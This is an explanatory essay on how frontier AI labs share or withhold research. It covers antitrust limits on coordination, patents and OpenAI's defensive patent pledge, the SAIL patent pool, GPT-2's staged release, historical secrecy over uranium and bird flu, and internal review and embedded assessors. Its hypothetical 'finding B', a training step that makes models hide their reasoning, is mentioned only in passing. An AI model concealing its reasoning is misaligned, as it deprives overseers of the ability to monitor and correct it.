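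A May brief by the Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes labs privately telling governments about new capabilities or early test results, and the Forum plans to try sharing with developers outside its membership. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a separate standards body, without government oversight, that could start by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. For finding B, a private channel is much better than silence because it warns the labs that use the step. But it leaves out universities, customers and any lab that hasn't joined, and outsiders can't tell whether anyone acted on the warning.

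### The antitrust suit

Rivals who exchange information in private also risk breaking competition law. Amodei published his call for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, and Altman and Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes a frontier lab, backed it the same day. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers alleged that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

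The theory behind the suit is that customers get worse products for their money if competitors agree not to improve them. Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that courts could treat an agreement to slow development as an agreement to restrict output, which the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, can forbid. The subscribers still have to show that there was an agreement. In *Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must allege more than that competitors acted alike. When chief executives publicly endorse an essay on the same day, they are saying similar things, but it is much less clear that they have promised each other anything.

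The labs disagree on whether they need a government waiver to discuss safety with each other. Amodei asked for a narrow one. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and didn't think it needed a waiver, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The talks he described were about safety, not a general slowdown.

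Critics see the request as self-serving. Hanley and Rao call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would keep smaller competitors out. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that labs need no exemption for genuine safety work because the law doesn't prohibit it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports both remarks. Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

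Much of this disagreement disappears if we separate sharing a finding from agreeing on a pace of development. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, as long as they left out prices, output and business plans. Finding B fits that description fairly well, but a promise not to train a larger model until next year does not, and Mondaq's article notes that the 2014 statement doesn't necessarily settle such cases. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to take data.

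Meserole has asked for clear guidance on what members may exchange, and the Justice Department has invited labs to raise their concerns with it. Until guidance comes, a lab whose lawyers worry about a private exchange can publish the finding instead. Smaller competitors then get the same warning as the largest labs, so publishing is hard to portray as a way of shutting them out.

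## Patents and royalty-free pledges

A lab that holds a patent on a method can publish the method and still stop other people from using it. In 2015, OpenAI's founders encouraged researchers to publish and promised that the lab's patents "(if any) will be shared with the world".

An inventor who wants a patent has to describe the invention well enough for a skilled reader to reproduce it. In return, the government lets the inventor stop everyone else, including people who worked it out on their own, from using it for about twenty years from the filing date. The owner of a trade secret discloses nothing and can sue a thief, but not a rival who finds the same method independently. A lab that publishes without seeking a patent gets no exclusive rights, but nobody else can patent the method afterwards, because a patent has to cover something new.

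These are the choices for finding A, the training method that halves the computing power a model needs.

| What the lab does with finding A | Can others read it? | Can others use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it secret | No | Yes, if they find it themselves |
| Patents it and charges for licences | Yes, usually 18 months after filing | Only with permission, even if they found it themselves |
| Patents it and pledges not to sue | Yes, usually 18 months after filing | Yes, while they meet the conditions and the pledge stands |
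| Publishes it without a patent | Yes, at once | Yes, unless someone already has a patent that covers it |

*What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026), a study by the patent consultancy PatentVest, reports that OpenAI published its work on reinforcement learning from human feedback and on how models improve with scale without patenting either. PatentVest says that publishing permanently bars later patents on that work. American law gives inventors a year after publishing to apply, though, and OpenAI has used it. In June 2022 its researchers explained how a model could learn to play Minecraft from unlabelled video, and in April 2023 the company applied for a patent on a broader version of the technique.

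Secrecy has its own legal risks. A rival may patent the method first, and American law protects the earlier user only if it had been using the method commercially for at least a year. Theft is also hard to prove. Blumberg's article *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on* reports that xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to get secrets. A judge dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had pointed only to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time. She dismissed an amended version in June, and xAI said it would appeal.

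### Why labs rarely patent training methods

A patent is useful only if its owner can tell who is using the invention. A rival would use a patented training method inside its own data centre, and the finished model wouldn't reveal the method or how much computing power went into it. The owner could make the rival hand over its records during a lawsuit, but would need some evidence to get that far. A rival could also train abroad, where an American patent doesn't apply. Importing the product of a patented process can infringe the patent, but a US appeals court held in 2003 that this rule covers physical goods and not information, and a model's weights look more like information.

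Product features, by contrast, are visible to anyone, and PatentVest found that OpenAI patents these. Its analysts read all the company's patents and found none on model architecture, pretraining or alignment. They found patents on editing text inside a document, making video, agents that click around a screen, and charging less for repeated input. OpenAI filed for one on its Canvas writing tool three days before releasing the tool. PatentVest overstates the pattern a little, since its own list includes the video technique and a group of patents on training, scaling and safety. But OpenAI hasn't patented the general method for building its models.

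A lab also can't sue until the patent office grants the patent, which often takes two years or more, and finding A is worth about 7.6 months of progress at the pace Epoch AI estimated in 2024. By the time the office published the application, 18 months after filing, the strongest rivals would probably have found the method themselves. Patenting finding A would therefore work much like an 18-month embargo, giving away little of the lab's lead but also bringing the lab little benefit.

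Google's transformer patents are the usual example of how little money AI research patents bring in. Uszkoreit (2017) explained the design on Google's research blog in *Transformer*, and Google also applied for patents on it. *Etienne Pot*, Patent Leaderboard's list of that inventor's patents, includes one on the "decoder-only" form that GPT models use. People in the industry commonly say that Google has earned nothing from these patents. Difficulty detecting infringement can't be the reason, since companies openly describe their models as transformers.

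Outsiders can only guess why Google hasn't sued its competitors over AI patents. MBHB's *OpenAI's patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024), written by patent lawyers, describes American software patents as difficult to get and even harder to enforce. The companies Google would be suing could also sue back. WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*, from the UN's patent agency, counts 1,083 generative-AI patent families (groups of filings on the same invention, often in different countries) at Google's parent company, 865 at Microsoft and 821 at IBM. Companies with portfolios that large tend not to sue each other.

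### What OpenAI owns

OpenAI filed no patents before mid-2022, so for more than six years its 2015 promise had nothing to apply to. By July 2026 it owned 69 patent families, by PatentVest's count. It had filed 49 itself, 16 came with the chip start-up Rain, and four came with the database company Rockset. The 69 families cover only about 35 distinct inventions, because OpenAI often files the same invention in several ways.

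Other counts of OpenAI's patents differ mostly in what they include. GreyB's *OpenAI Patents* lists 140, of which 46 have been granted, and probably includes every document in every country. WIPO found 35 filings in late 2025. All of these numbers are small beside Google's, and OpenAI isn't catching up. OpenAI filed 27 US patent applications in 2025 and Anthropic seven, while DeepSeek and xAI filed none on AI, according to Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026). Google filed 671. The true totals are larger because applications are published after an 18-month delay.

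By August 2024 OpenAI had nine patents, some of them granted only nine or ten months after filing. Getting a patent that fast costs extra and can shorten its term. According to The IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024), the most obvious explanation for the hurry is that OpenAI meant to enforce its patents or use them as bargaining chips in licensing talks.

### The 2024 pledge, clause by clause

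On 11 October 2024, about two months after that guess, OpenAI announced that it would use its patents only for defence (Law360, *OpenAI Says It Will Only Use Its Patents 'Defensively'*, 2024). The version now on its website, *Our approach to patents* (2025), has the same wording. The whole commitment is one sentence, which follows a general statement of support for other people's work on AI.

OpenAI's patent pledge begins, "We pledge to only use our patents defensively". Dennis Crouch, a law professor who writes the blog Patently-O, objected that OpenAI never defines "defensively". The word might mean suing only someone who has sued first, or it might also cover suing a company that OpenAI considers a threat. A reader of Crouch's post added a use in between, in which a company answers a demand for licence fees by pointing to its own patents and refusing to pay.

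OpenAI's pledge holds only "so long as a party does not threaten or assert a claim", and OpenAI didn't limit this to patent claims. Under a literal reading, a newspaper that trained its own model would lose its protection if it sued OpenAI over copyright, and xAI lost its protection when it sued over trade secrets. The next exception, for those who "initiate a proceeding", could include a person who complains to a regulator or asks the patent office to cancel one of OpenAI's patents. The pledge also excludes those who "help someone else in such activities against us", which might include a professor who testifies for writers suing OpenAI over copyright.

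The last exception is the widest. The pledge doesn't protect people who "engage in activities that harm us or our users", and Crouch asked what those activities might be. MBHB's lawyers thought the words could cover competing with OpenAI in any market, or criticising it fairly. They also thought OpenAI could claim harm to its users if another company's model made things up for customers the two companies share. A court might well read "harm" more narrowly. But safety researchers have a particular reason to worry, since publishing a way around ChatGPT's safeguards arguably harms its users, even if the paper leads to a fix.

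The pledge also covers only patents, so OpenAI can still enforce its copyrights, trade secrets and terms of service, as the law professor Shubha Ghosh noted in Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI’s Recent Patent Pledge*. MBHB thought that if OpenAI sold its patents, the buyer probably wouldn't have to honour the pledge.

Crouch contrasted OpenAI's pledge with IBM's 2005 pledge. IBM named 500 patents and irrevocably committed not to assert them against open source software, so programmers could check which patents were covered and rely on the pledge permanently. OpenAI has named no patents and hasn't said how long its promise lasts.

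Tesla's 2014 pledge is closer to OpenAI's. Tesla said it would not assert its patents against anyone who used its technology "in good faith", which was about as vague as OpenAI's wording. It later explained that good faith excluded companies that assert intellectual property rights against Tesla, challenge its patents or sell knock-offs of its products. It also listed the patents the pledge covered, which were hundreds out of thousands. OpenAI could clarify its pledge in the same way, but it did not immediately reply when Law360 asked what it would count as harm.

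The Australian company CAP-XX sued a Tesla subsidiary in 2019 over supercapacitors, which store energy. In 2023 Tesla sued CAP-XX over two patents outside its pledged list, and the companies settled both disputes in 2024. Most people would call Tesla's suit defensive, and a company in OpenAI's position would probably want to use its patents the same way.

Crouch suspected that OpenAI's pledge was mostly public relations, because the company had so little to pledge. He cited a pending application that claimed the use of a language model to edit text on a user's instructions, which he thought described no new technology. He added that market leaders rarely need patents until their competitors begin to catch up. OpenAI's portfolio and its competitors have both grown since then, so the pledge's vague exceptions matter more now.

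### Can a company take a pledge back?

England's High Court considered the effect of a patent pledge in July 2024, in a dispute between vaccine makers. On 8 October 2020, Moderna announced that "while the pandemic continues" it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents against companies making vaccines to fight it. In an update on 7 March 2022, it promised never to enforce the patents on vaccines for 92 poorer countries, but said it expected companies elsewhere to respect its rights. That September it sued Pfizer and BioNTech. They argued that the pledge had protected them until 5 May 2023, when the World Health Organization ended its COVID-19 emergency.

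In *Pfizer Inc & Anor v Modernatx Inc* (2024), Mr Justice Richards of the High Court of Justice held that Moderna's pledge not to enforce its patents counted as consent, although there was no contract. He reasoned that a patent is only a right to stop other people from using an invention, so an owner who says it won't enforce one is in effect allowing them to use it. Pfizer and BioNTech therefore had permission for the 17 months between the two announcements.

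But he also held that Moderna could withdraw its consent without giving reasonable notice, and had done so in March 2022. The pledge ended with the standard warning in American listed companies' announcements that forward-looking statements are "neither promises nor guarantees". He thought a reasonable reader would conclude from it that Moderna might change its mind. He found no contract either, because Moderna had made no offer, and Pfizer and BioNTech had accepted nothing and given nothing in return. They conceded that they had not changed their plans because of the pledge.

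In *Moderna's U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate*, Contreras (2024), a law professor at the University of Utah, welcomed the finding that a pledge can have legal force but thought the judge had read far too much into a stock paragraph meant to prevent shareholder lawsuits. He warned that letting companies retract their pledges at will would damage industries that depend on such pledges, such as telecommunications. He also doubted that Pfizer had been unaffected, since it would have priced its vaccine differently if it had expected to pay royalties.

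He seems right about the paragraph, but Pfizer might have lost even without it. The judge said that, in ordinary English, a person can give consent and then withdraw it. A contract would have made the consent irrevocable, but a press release addressed to the whole world rarely creates one. Pfizer and BioNTech later appealed over the patent's validity and lost, The Sun reported in 2025, so Moderna is entitled to damages for sales after March 2022.

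Some of this helps people who rely on OpenAI's pledge. OpenAI's statement has no disclaimer that it isn't a promise. Lawyers at MBHB wrote that a statement on a website would be no defence to a patent suit, but in England, after Moderna's case, it probably would be one until it was withdrawn.

The rest of the ruling is less comforting. Moderna tied its promise to the end of the pandemic and still got out early. OpenAI gave no period at all, which makes it easier to argue that the company can stop whenever it likes. The judge also thought "while the pandemic continues" was too vague, because a manufacturer needs to know when its sales begin to infringe. A company trying to work out whether it "harms" OpenAI's users has the same difficulty. OpenAI confidentially filed to go public in June 2026, according to PatentVest. If it repeats the pledge as a listed company, its lawyers will presumably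 add the paragraph that let Moderna change its mind.

The judge accepted expert evidence that, under American law, a company can retract a waiver only until the other side has materially changed its position in reliance on it. A small lab that wants to rely on the pledge would therefore have a stronger case if it kept a record showing that it built its product because of the pledge. Better still, it could ask OpenAI for a written licence. The judge thought Moderna's pledge was useful mainly as a sign that the company would agree to such requests.

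### The Shared AI License Foundation

On 8 April 2026, Anthropic, Genentech, IBM, Meta and Microsoft launched the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL), a firmer arrangement than a pledge, in which members license patents to one another. According to its launch statement (2026), eBay and TD Bank joined as board observers, and Block and Figma joined as members.

Scherer (2026), in *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership*, describes a patent commons whose members may use one another's patents for foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products build on, and for the software that makes them work, including training software. The licence excludes hardware, user applications, user interfaces and field-specific versions of a model. Each member pays $25,000 a year and no royalties, while a single patent dispute typically costs millions. The commons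 is modelled on the Open Invention Network, whose thousands of members agree not to assert patents against the Linux operating system.

A licence of this kind solves some of the problems with a pledge. It is a contract, so a member can't simply change its mind. A patent's buyer normally has to respect the licences its previous owner granted, which matters because companies often sell old patents to firms that make their money by suing. The foundation gave the danger of such sales as one of its reasons for existing.

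The pool is smaller than its publicity suggests. According to its launch statement, members have filed or acquired more than 33,000 patent families since 2019, but that figure appears to include all their patents from those years, on any subject. Scherer cites estimates that about 4.3% of IBM's portfolio would qualify for the licence, 3% of Microsoft's and 1.7% of Meta's. If those shares hold for the 33,000, the pool contains between about 600 and 1,400 families. IBM owns about 60% of the qualifying patents and Microsoft 32%. Anthropic owns 0.3%, and most of its patents are older ones that it acquired. It therefore gives up almost nothing for a lot of legal protection.

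As of April 2026, OpenAI, Alphabet, Nvidia and xAI had not joined. Alphabet would contribute a great deal if it did, but OpenAI would contribute little because its patents are mostly on applications and interfaces, which the licence excludes. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution suggested that several top companies prefer to keep their technology to themselves because they are doing well with it. No Chinese company had joined either. Linda Biel, the foundation's manager, said the foundation hadn't ruled them out but didn't want to admit companies with a history of ignoring intellectual property rights.

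The licence doesn't cover non-members, who can read the patents but may still be sued by a member. In principle almost any organisation can join by paying the fee, and early-stage companies may get a discount. For a start-up with investors, $25,000 is an affordable way to reduce the risk of being sued, but it's a lot for a university group with one doctoral student working on training methods. Because nobody can use the pool without paying, this is still some way from sharing patents with the world.

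The pool also does not protect its members from patent holders outside it. Brittain's *Anthropic sued for infringing neural network technology patents* reports that the University of Tennessee Research Foundation sued Anthropic in July 2026, in what is thought to be the first patent suit against the company. Reuters' *Anthropic et OpenAI poursuivis en justice pour violation présumée des brevets d'inventeurs* reports that a company holding the patents of two computer scientists has also sued Anthropic and OpenAI over five patents on neural networks. Neither plaintiff is a rival lab. A company that only owns patents has no products, so the labs can't threaten to sue it back, and it has no reason to join a pool that pays no royalties.

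### What a pledge would do for finding A

Suppose a lab discovers how to train a model with half the computing power, keeps the method secret, and lets everyone use its patents free of charge. A university department could then copy the lab's patented document editor, but it still wouldn't know how to train a model with less computing power. The lab's offer could be sincere and still share nothing that matters to the AI race or to science. OpenAI is in roughly this position today, since its most valuable methods aren't in its patents.

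If the lab patents finding A and then pledges the patent, readers can study the idea and at least one way of carrying it out. But the lab doesn't have to update the patent with what it later learns about making the method work at full scale. If the patented version saves 30% and the lab's own version saves 50%, a $10 million training run would cost $7 million for someone following the patent and $5 million for the lab. The pledge gives others permission to use the method, but the additional $2 million saving depends on know-how that only the lab has.

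A defender of pledges can fairly reply that permission is useful, especially to people with little money. A small lab might discover finding A two years after the patent holder did. Independent discovery would be no defence, and the lab probably couldn't afford a lawsuit even if it would win. Academics are also more exposed than many of them realise. In *Madey v. Duke University* (2002), a US appeals court left researchers almost no exemption from patent law, even at universities that make no profit from the work. A pledge from a company with thousands of patents, such as IBM or Google, could spare small labs and academics serious legal trouble.

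Publishing finding A without a patent would protect its users better than a pledge would, at least against the lab itself. They wouldn't have to avoid "harming" the lab to use the method, and the lab couldn't withdraw its permission later. A lab that wants to share a method has two plausible reasons to patent it anyway. It may want to be able to threaten a countersuit if another company sues it. Or it may want to attach conditions, for instance by licensing finding A only to developers who test their models for dangerous abilities. Such conditions are attractive, but to enforce them the lab would have to find out who was using the method.

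### Inventions made by AI

Patents may become less available as AI does more of the research. In the United States only a human being can be an inventor, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), after Stephen Thaler named his AI system as the inventor on two patent applications. In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office said that people could patent inventions they made with AI if they had contributed significantly. It replaced that guidance in November 2025 and now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. It asks whether a person conceived the invention, that is, formed a definite idea of the complete invention in their own mind.

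Whether the lab can patent finding A depends on who had the idea. If a researcher thought of a particular change to the training schedule and had AI agents run the experiments, the researcher is the inventor and the lab can apply for a patent. If the researcher asked a model for a way to halve the computing power, and the model proposed the method and tested it, the researcher contributed only a goal. The lab then probably can't get a valid patent, however much it spent on the work.

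The requirement that a patent name a human inventor favours secrecy, because a trade secret doesn't need one. A lab that can't patent a method has to either hide it or give it away, and a company with competitors will usually hide it. The effect is small for now, since labs hardly ever patent training methods that people invent either. It will matter more for drugs, materials and other inventions that companies normally patent, where losing patents could lead them to hide research they would otherwise have disclosed.

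The rule may also be hard to enforce at first, because patent examiners generally accept the inventors named on an application. But a rival accused of infringement has good reason to check them, and AI labs keep detailed logs of what their agents do. The rival's lawyers could ask for those logs to see when the idea first appeared and whether a person or a model wrote it down.

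## Choosing how much to release, when and to whom

Patents seldom control who learns a training method, so a lab that wants to share only part of a finding has to set the terms itself. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) divided that choice into content (what to release), timing (when) and distribution (to whom). They noted that researchers already make such choices for practical and commercial reasons. Researchers seldom publish everything another team would need to repeat their work, and they promote some papers widely while leaving others to specialists.

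### Between publication and silence

| Form of release | What speaks for it | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Embargo (the whole paper after a fixed delay) | Defenders get time to prepare, and the lab keeps its lead for most of the time it could have kept it anyway | The lab can keep moving the date |
| Staged release (one step at a time, watching the effects) | The lab can stop if an early step goes badly | Harm may take longer to appear than the lab waits |
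| Results without the method | Governments and the public learn what is possible | Outsiders can't check the result, and rivals learn that the goal is reachable |
| Access for vetted researchers | Critics can test the work before attackers see it | Somebody has to choose the researchers, and one of them may leak |
| Disclosure to governments | Officials can warn the people who run vulnerable systems | The public can't judge the response, and a government may use the finding itself |
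| Embedded assessors (outside evaluators working inside the lab) | Experts see evidence that is too sensitive to publish | The lab usually picks the assessors and can cut what they write |

A lab can combine these options. For example, after finding weaknesses in internet cryptography, OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government, announced the result and withheld the method.

When the danger is unclear, a lab has good reason to start with a narrow release, because it can release more later but can't take anything back. This only works if something forces the lab to consider releasing more, since nobody inside a busy company has much reason to reopen an old decision to withhold research. An embargo needs an end date for the same reason.

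### GPT-2, released in four sizes

OpenAI ran the best-known experiment in partial release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text convincingly for several paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it published the paper immediately but released the model in steps.

| Date in 2019 | Largest model anyone could download | What else OpenAI released or shared |
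|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | The paper, but not the training data or training code |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four sizes, and private access to the two larger models for some researchers |
| 20 August | 774 million | A report on the first six months, and a standard legal agreement for sharing models between institutions |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Software for detecting GPT-2's text |

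Between the stages of GPT-2's release, OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse and talked to security specialists about better-organised groups. It found discussion of misuse, mostly among people with little skill, but no strong evidence of misuse on a meaningful scale. It also gave four research institutions early access. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of the model's articles on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI gave the small gap between the last two as a reason for releasing the full model. A team at the Middlebury Institute found that a little extra training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for any of four extremist ideologies.

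OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text. But if one article in a hundred were machine-written and the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human articles, about five of every six articles it flagged would be human-written. Out of 10,000 articles, it would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 of the 9,900 human ones. OpenAI thought the detector was not accurate enough to be used alone.

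Critics objected from the first day. According to Whittlestone and Ovadya, the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way of getting publicity. The claim of futility gained some support in August, when two graduate students at Brown University released their own copy of the full-size model. They had followed the published method and used about $50,000 of donated cloud computing. OpenAI withheld its own version for about ten more weeks, although anyone could download the students' copy.

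OpenAI held back the model's weights but published how it was trained. That gained about six months, during which several groups studied the model and nobody appears to have done much harm with it. This doesn't prove Altman was right that the worry was misplaced, since nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had released all four sizes in February. But the model was not very dangerous, which probably explains the lack of harm better than the release schedule does.

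OpenAI's staged release would be hard to repeat with today's models. It relied on each size being only slightly better than the last, so that OpenAI could learn about the large model by watching the small one. If the ability to break into well-protected systems appears suddenly in a larger model, watching the smaller ones won't reveal it in advance. For a method like finding A, which halves the computing power a model needs, a lab would publish the size of the reduction first, then the idea, then the working settings. OpenAI published the first two together in February, so it had no chance to stop between them.

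### Uranium in 1939 and 1940

Physicists faced a harder version of this choice in early 1939, after they learned that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If the split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction was possible, and perhaps a bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in the United States, Britain and France not to publish their neutron measurements. The historian Spencer Weart tells the story in *Scientists with a Secret* (1976).

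Enrico Fermi thought the danger remote but went along with his colleagues in withholding results. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused, because an American group had already let out part of the news, they doubted that everyone would keep quiet, and they wanted credit for their work. In April 1939 they reported in *Nature* that each split uranium nucleus released about 3.5 neutrons, which was too high but close enough to suggest that a chain reaction was possible. Within days two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about the possibility of a new explosive. The Americans then published as well.

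A year later, physicists did manage to hold back sensitive research. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the discovery of element 93, the first step towards plutonium, and the British protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then organised a committee to which American journals sent papers on uranium. If the committee saw a danger, the author agreed to delay publication. The journals recorded when each paper had arrived and printed many of them after the war, so nobody lost credit for being first.

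Szilard had also persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite that seemed to absorb too many neutrons, and the project there turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much the secrecy mattered, because some German scientists suspected that impurities had spoiled Bothe's measurement. Still, it is one of the few cases in which withholding a result plausibly slowed a rival.

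Withholding research can also reveal information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on uranium fission, concluded that it had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

### Bird flu in 2011 and 2012

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from one person to another. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each made a version of the virus, or a hybrid containing part of it, that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

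That December an American advisory board on biosecurity recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The details would go only to people who needed them, such as health officials looking for the same mutations in wild viruses. The journals were willing to consider this if the US government could set up a way to get the details to those people.

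In February 2012 experts meeting at the World Health Organization concluded that there was no practical way to decide who should get the details of the bird flu experiments, or to keep them from spreading further. Fouchier had already described the work at a conference in Malta, and reviewers had read the papers. In March the US biosecurity board that had advised withholding the details considered revised versions and supported publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had granted him an export licence. Flu researchers also agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year.

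The uranium committee had several advantages that the flu board lacked. It acted before most people had seen the papers, worked through the few journals everyone used, and protected the authors' claim to be first. The authors also shared an enemy. The flu board was trying to pull back results that were already circulating. It had no list of trusted readers ready, and scientists in many countries had good reasons to want the details.

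Frontier labs, like the physicists of 1940, are few and can talk to each other. But labs publish on their own websites, where no outside editor can stop a paper, and their staff change employers often. Credit is easier to protect than it used to be. A lab can publish a hash of an unreleased paper, and when the paper comes out, anyone can check that the lab had it on the earlier date. Adding random characters to the text before hashing it prevents people from recovering it by guessing, as someone did with the title of Anthropic's lattice paper. Hashing would have met Joliot's objection about credit, but not his doubt that others would keep quiet.

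The flu case suggests something simpler for finding C, the cryptographic weakness. The list of vetted readers has to exist before the finding does.

### A review in order

In 2019, after the argument over GPT-2, Whittlestone and Ovadya posed five questions for a field that wants to change how it publishes. They asked what the options for release are, when researchers should use each one, what process should govern the decision, who should take part, and who should manage and pay for the process. They didn't answer these questions, but the cases above provide most of an answer for a single lab.

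The researchers who have the result should make the first written proposal for how to release it, naming the people who might misuse it, because they know best what a reader could do with it. They could do some of this before the experiments begin. Medical researchers already submit their plans to ethics boards, and Whittlestone and Ovadya suggested a similar early review for AI, though they granted that the uses of very general research are hard to predict. For finding C, an early review would have meant that, before anyone asked the model to attack a cipher, the researchers agreed on whom to warn.

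A small panel of people who gain nothing from the decision should choose how much to release, when and to whom. It should include someone from security, someone from safety research and at least one outsider, and exclude anyone whose bonus depends on a product the paper might reflect badly on. The NeurIPS conference tried a version of this in 2020, when it required authors to describe the impact of their work and rejected four papers on ethical grounds after advice from ethics reviewers.

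In 2019 Google published its criteria for releasing research, which were the scale of the benefits against the possible harm, how unusual the work was, and what could be done to reduce the harm. These suit the question of misuse well, but they should include a separate entry for commercial harm, so that a panel that blocks a finding to protect revenue has to record that reason. Whittlestone and Ovadya hoped that an established process would stop labs from using misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves, and it's hard to see how it could unless labs record commercial reasons separately from misuse.

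A lab employee whose paper is refused should be able to appeal to someone outside the chain of command, through a route at least as good as the one the outside evaluator Transluce negotiated for its 2026 work at OpenAI. Transluce's disputes go from its contact at the company to executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce can also approach directly.

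Every refusal to publish should expire. A panel might withhold a paper for four months, after which the paper would come out unless the panel met and refused again with new reasons. The panel should also reconsider early if a rival publishes the method, a fix becomes available, or the paper turns out to contain something other labs need for safety.

Researchers were fairly open to pre-publication review, at least in 2019. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey of people who had papers accepted at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 answered at least part of the survey between 16 September and 13 October 2019, when three of the four GPT-2 models were out. Of these respondents, 59% agreed that institutions should practise pre-publication review for work with some chance of harm,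 20% strongly and 39% somewhat.

Zhang and colleagues defined review as serious discussion of the ethics of publishing and didn't ask whether anyone should be able to block a paper. The 59% figure therefore measures support for discussion before publication and may overstate support for a veto. Among the same researchers, 84% said that authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. Each person saw three of seven items, so each of these percentages is based on at most about 225 answers, which is still enough to distinguish 84% from 22%. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between people in universities and people in companies.

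Frontier labs today tend to do the reverse of what these researchers wanted, selling access to the trained model while keeping even a general description of the method secret. But the survey is seven years old, its sample leaned towards university researchers, and its questions did not cover methods that speed up automated AI research. Some respondents would probably answer differently now.

### How review went wrong at Google DeepMind

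In April 2025 the Financial Times described a review process at Google DeepMind that mainly held back publication. According to current and former staff, the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several people before a paper could go out. One employee said the company had blocked a paper revealing weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might have looked like a hostile tit-for-tat.

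A person close to DeepMind disputed that last account, saying the company doesn't block papers on security flaws and routinely publishes them after giving affected companies a chance to fix the flaws. DeepMind officially replied that its changes preserved its teams' ability to publish.

The six-month embargo is the easiest part to defend because it has a fixed length and covers roughly the period in which a method is valuable to rivals. But the word "strategic" is so broad that a manager could use it to delay almost any good paper on the company's main product. A finding like B, that a common training step makes models hide their reasoning, would surely count as strategic, and in six months other labs could train another generation of models with the same step.

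Requiring several approvals blocks more sound papers than one might expect. If four people must each approve a paper, and each independently rejects one sound paper in ten, only about two thirds of sound papers get through (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). That loss would be worth accepting if each approver looked for a different danger, but approvers who all work for the same product organisation mostly add chances for a paper to be rejected.

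If the employee's account is right, withholding the ChatGPT paper was a mistake for a different reason. OpenAI, which could have fixed the weaknesses, and its customers needed the paper most, and a private warning followed by publication would have served both. Fear of seeming hostile has nothing to do with attackers or the race, and a panel that had to record its reason would have found this one awkward to write down.

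Other labs have since moved the same way, and in each case the people who control publication are also responsible for the product. The Information reported in October 2025 that Meta had added another round of review, by the new team that builds its leading models, for papers from FAIR, its long-established research group. In December 2025 Wired reported that an economist had left OpenAI after complaining that its economic research was drifting towards advocacy, and that the company had grown more guarded about work showing harm to jobs. OpenAI said it had broadened the work.

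### Assessors inside the labs

Embedded assessors are meant to avoid this problem, because they see what the lab won't publish and then publish their own conclusions. Amodei promised such assessors on 12 September 2026, and Altman said the same day that OpenAI would also give them "employee-like access". Both men's companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to independent assessment.

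Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about safety work would help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Anthropic therefore shows this information to evaluators, who share their evidence and conclusions with the public. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison isn't perfect. The main difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners.

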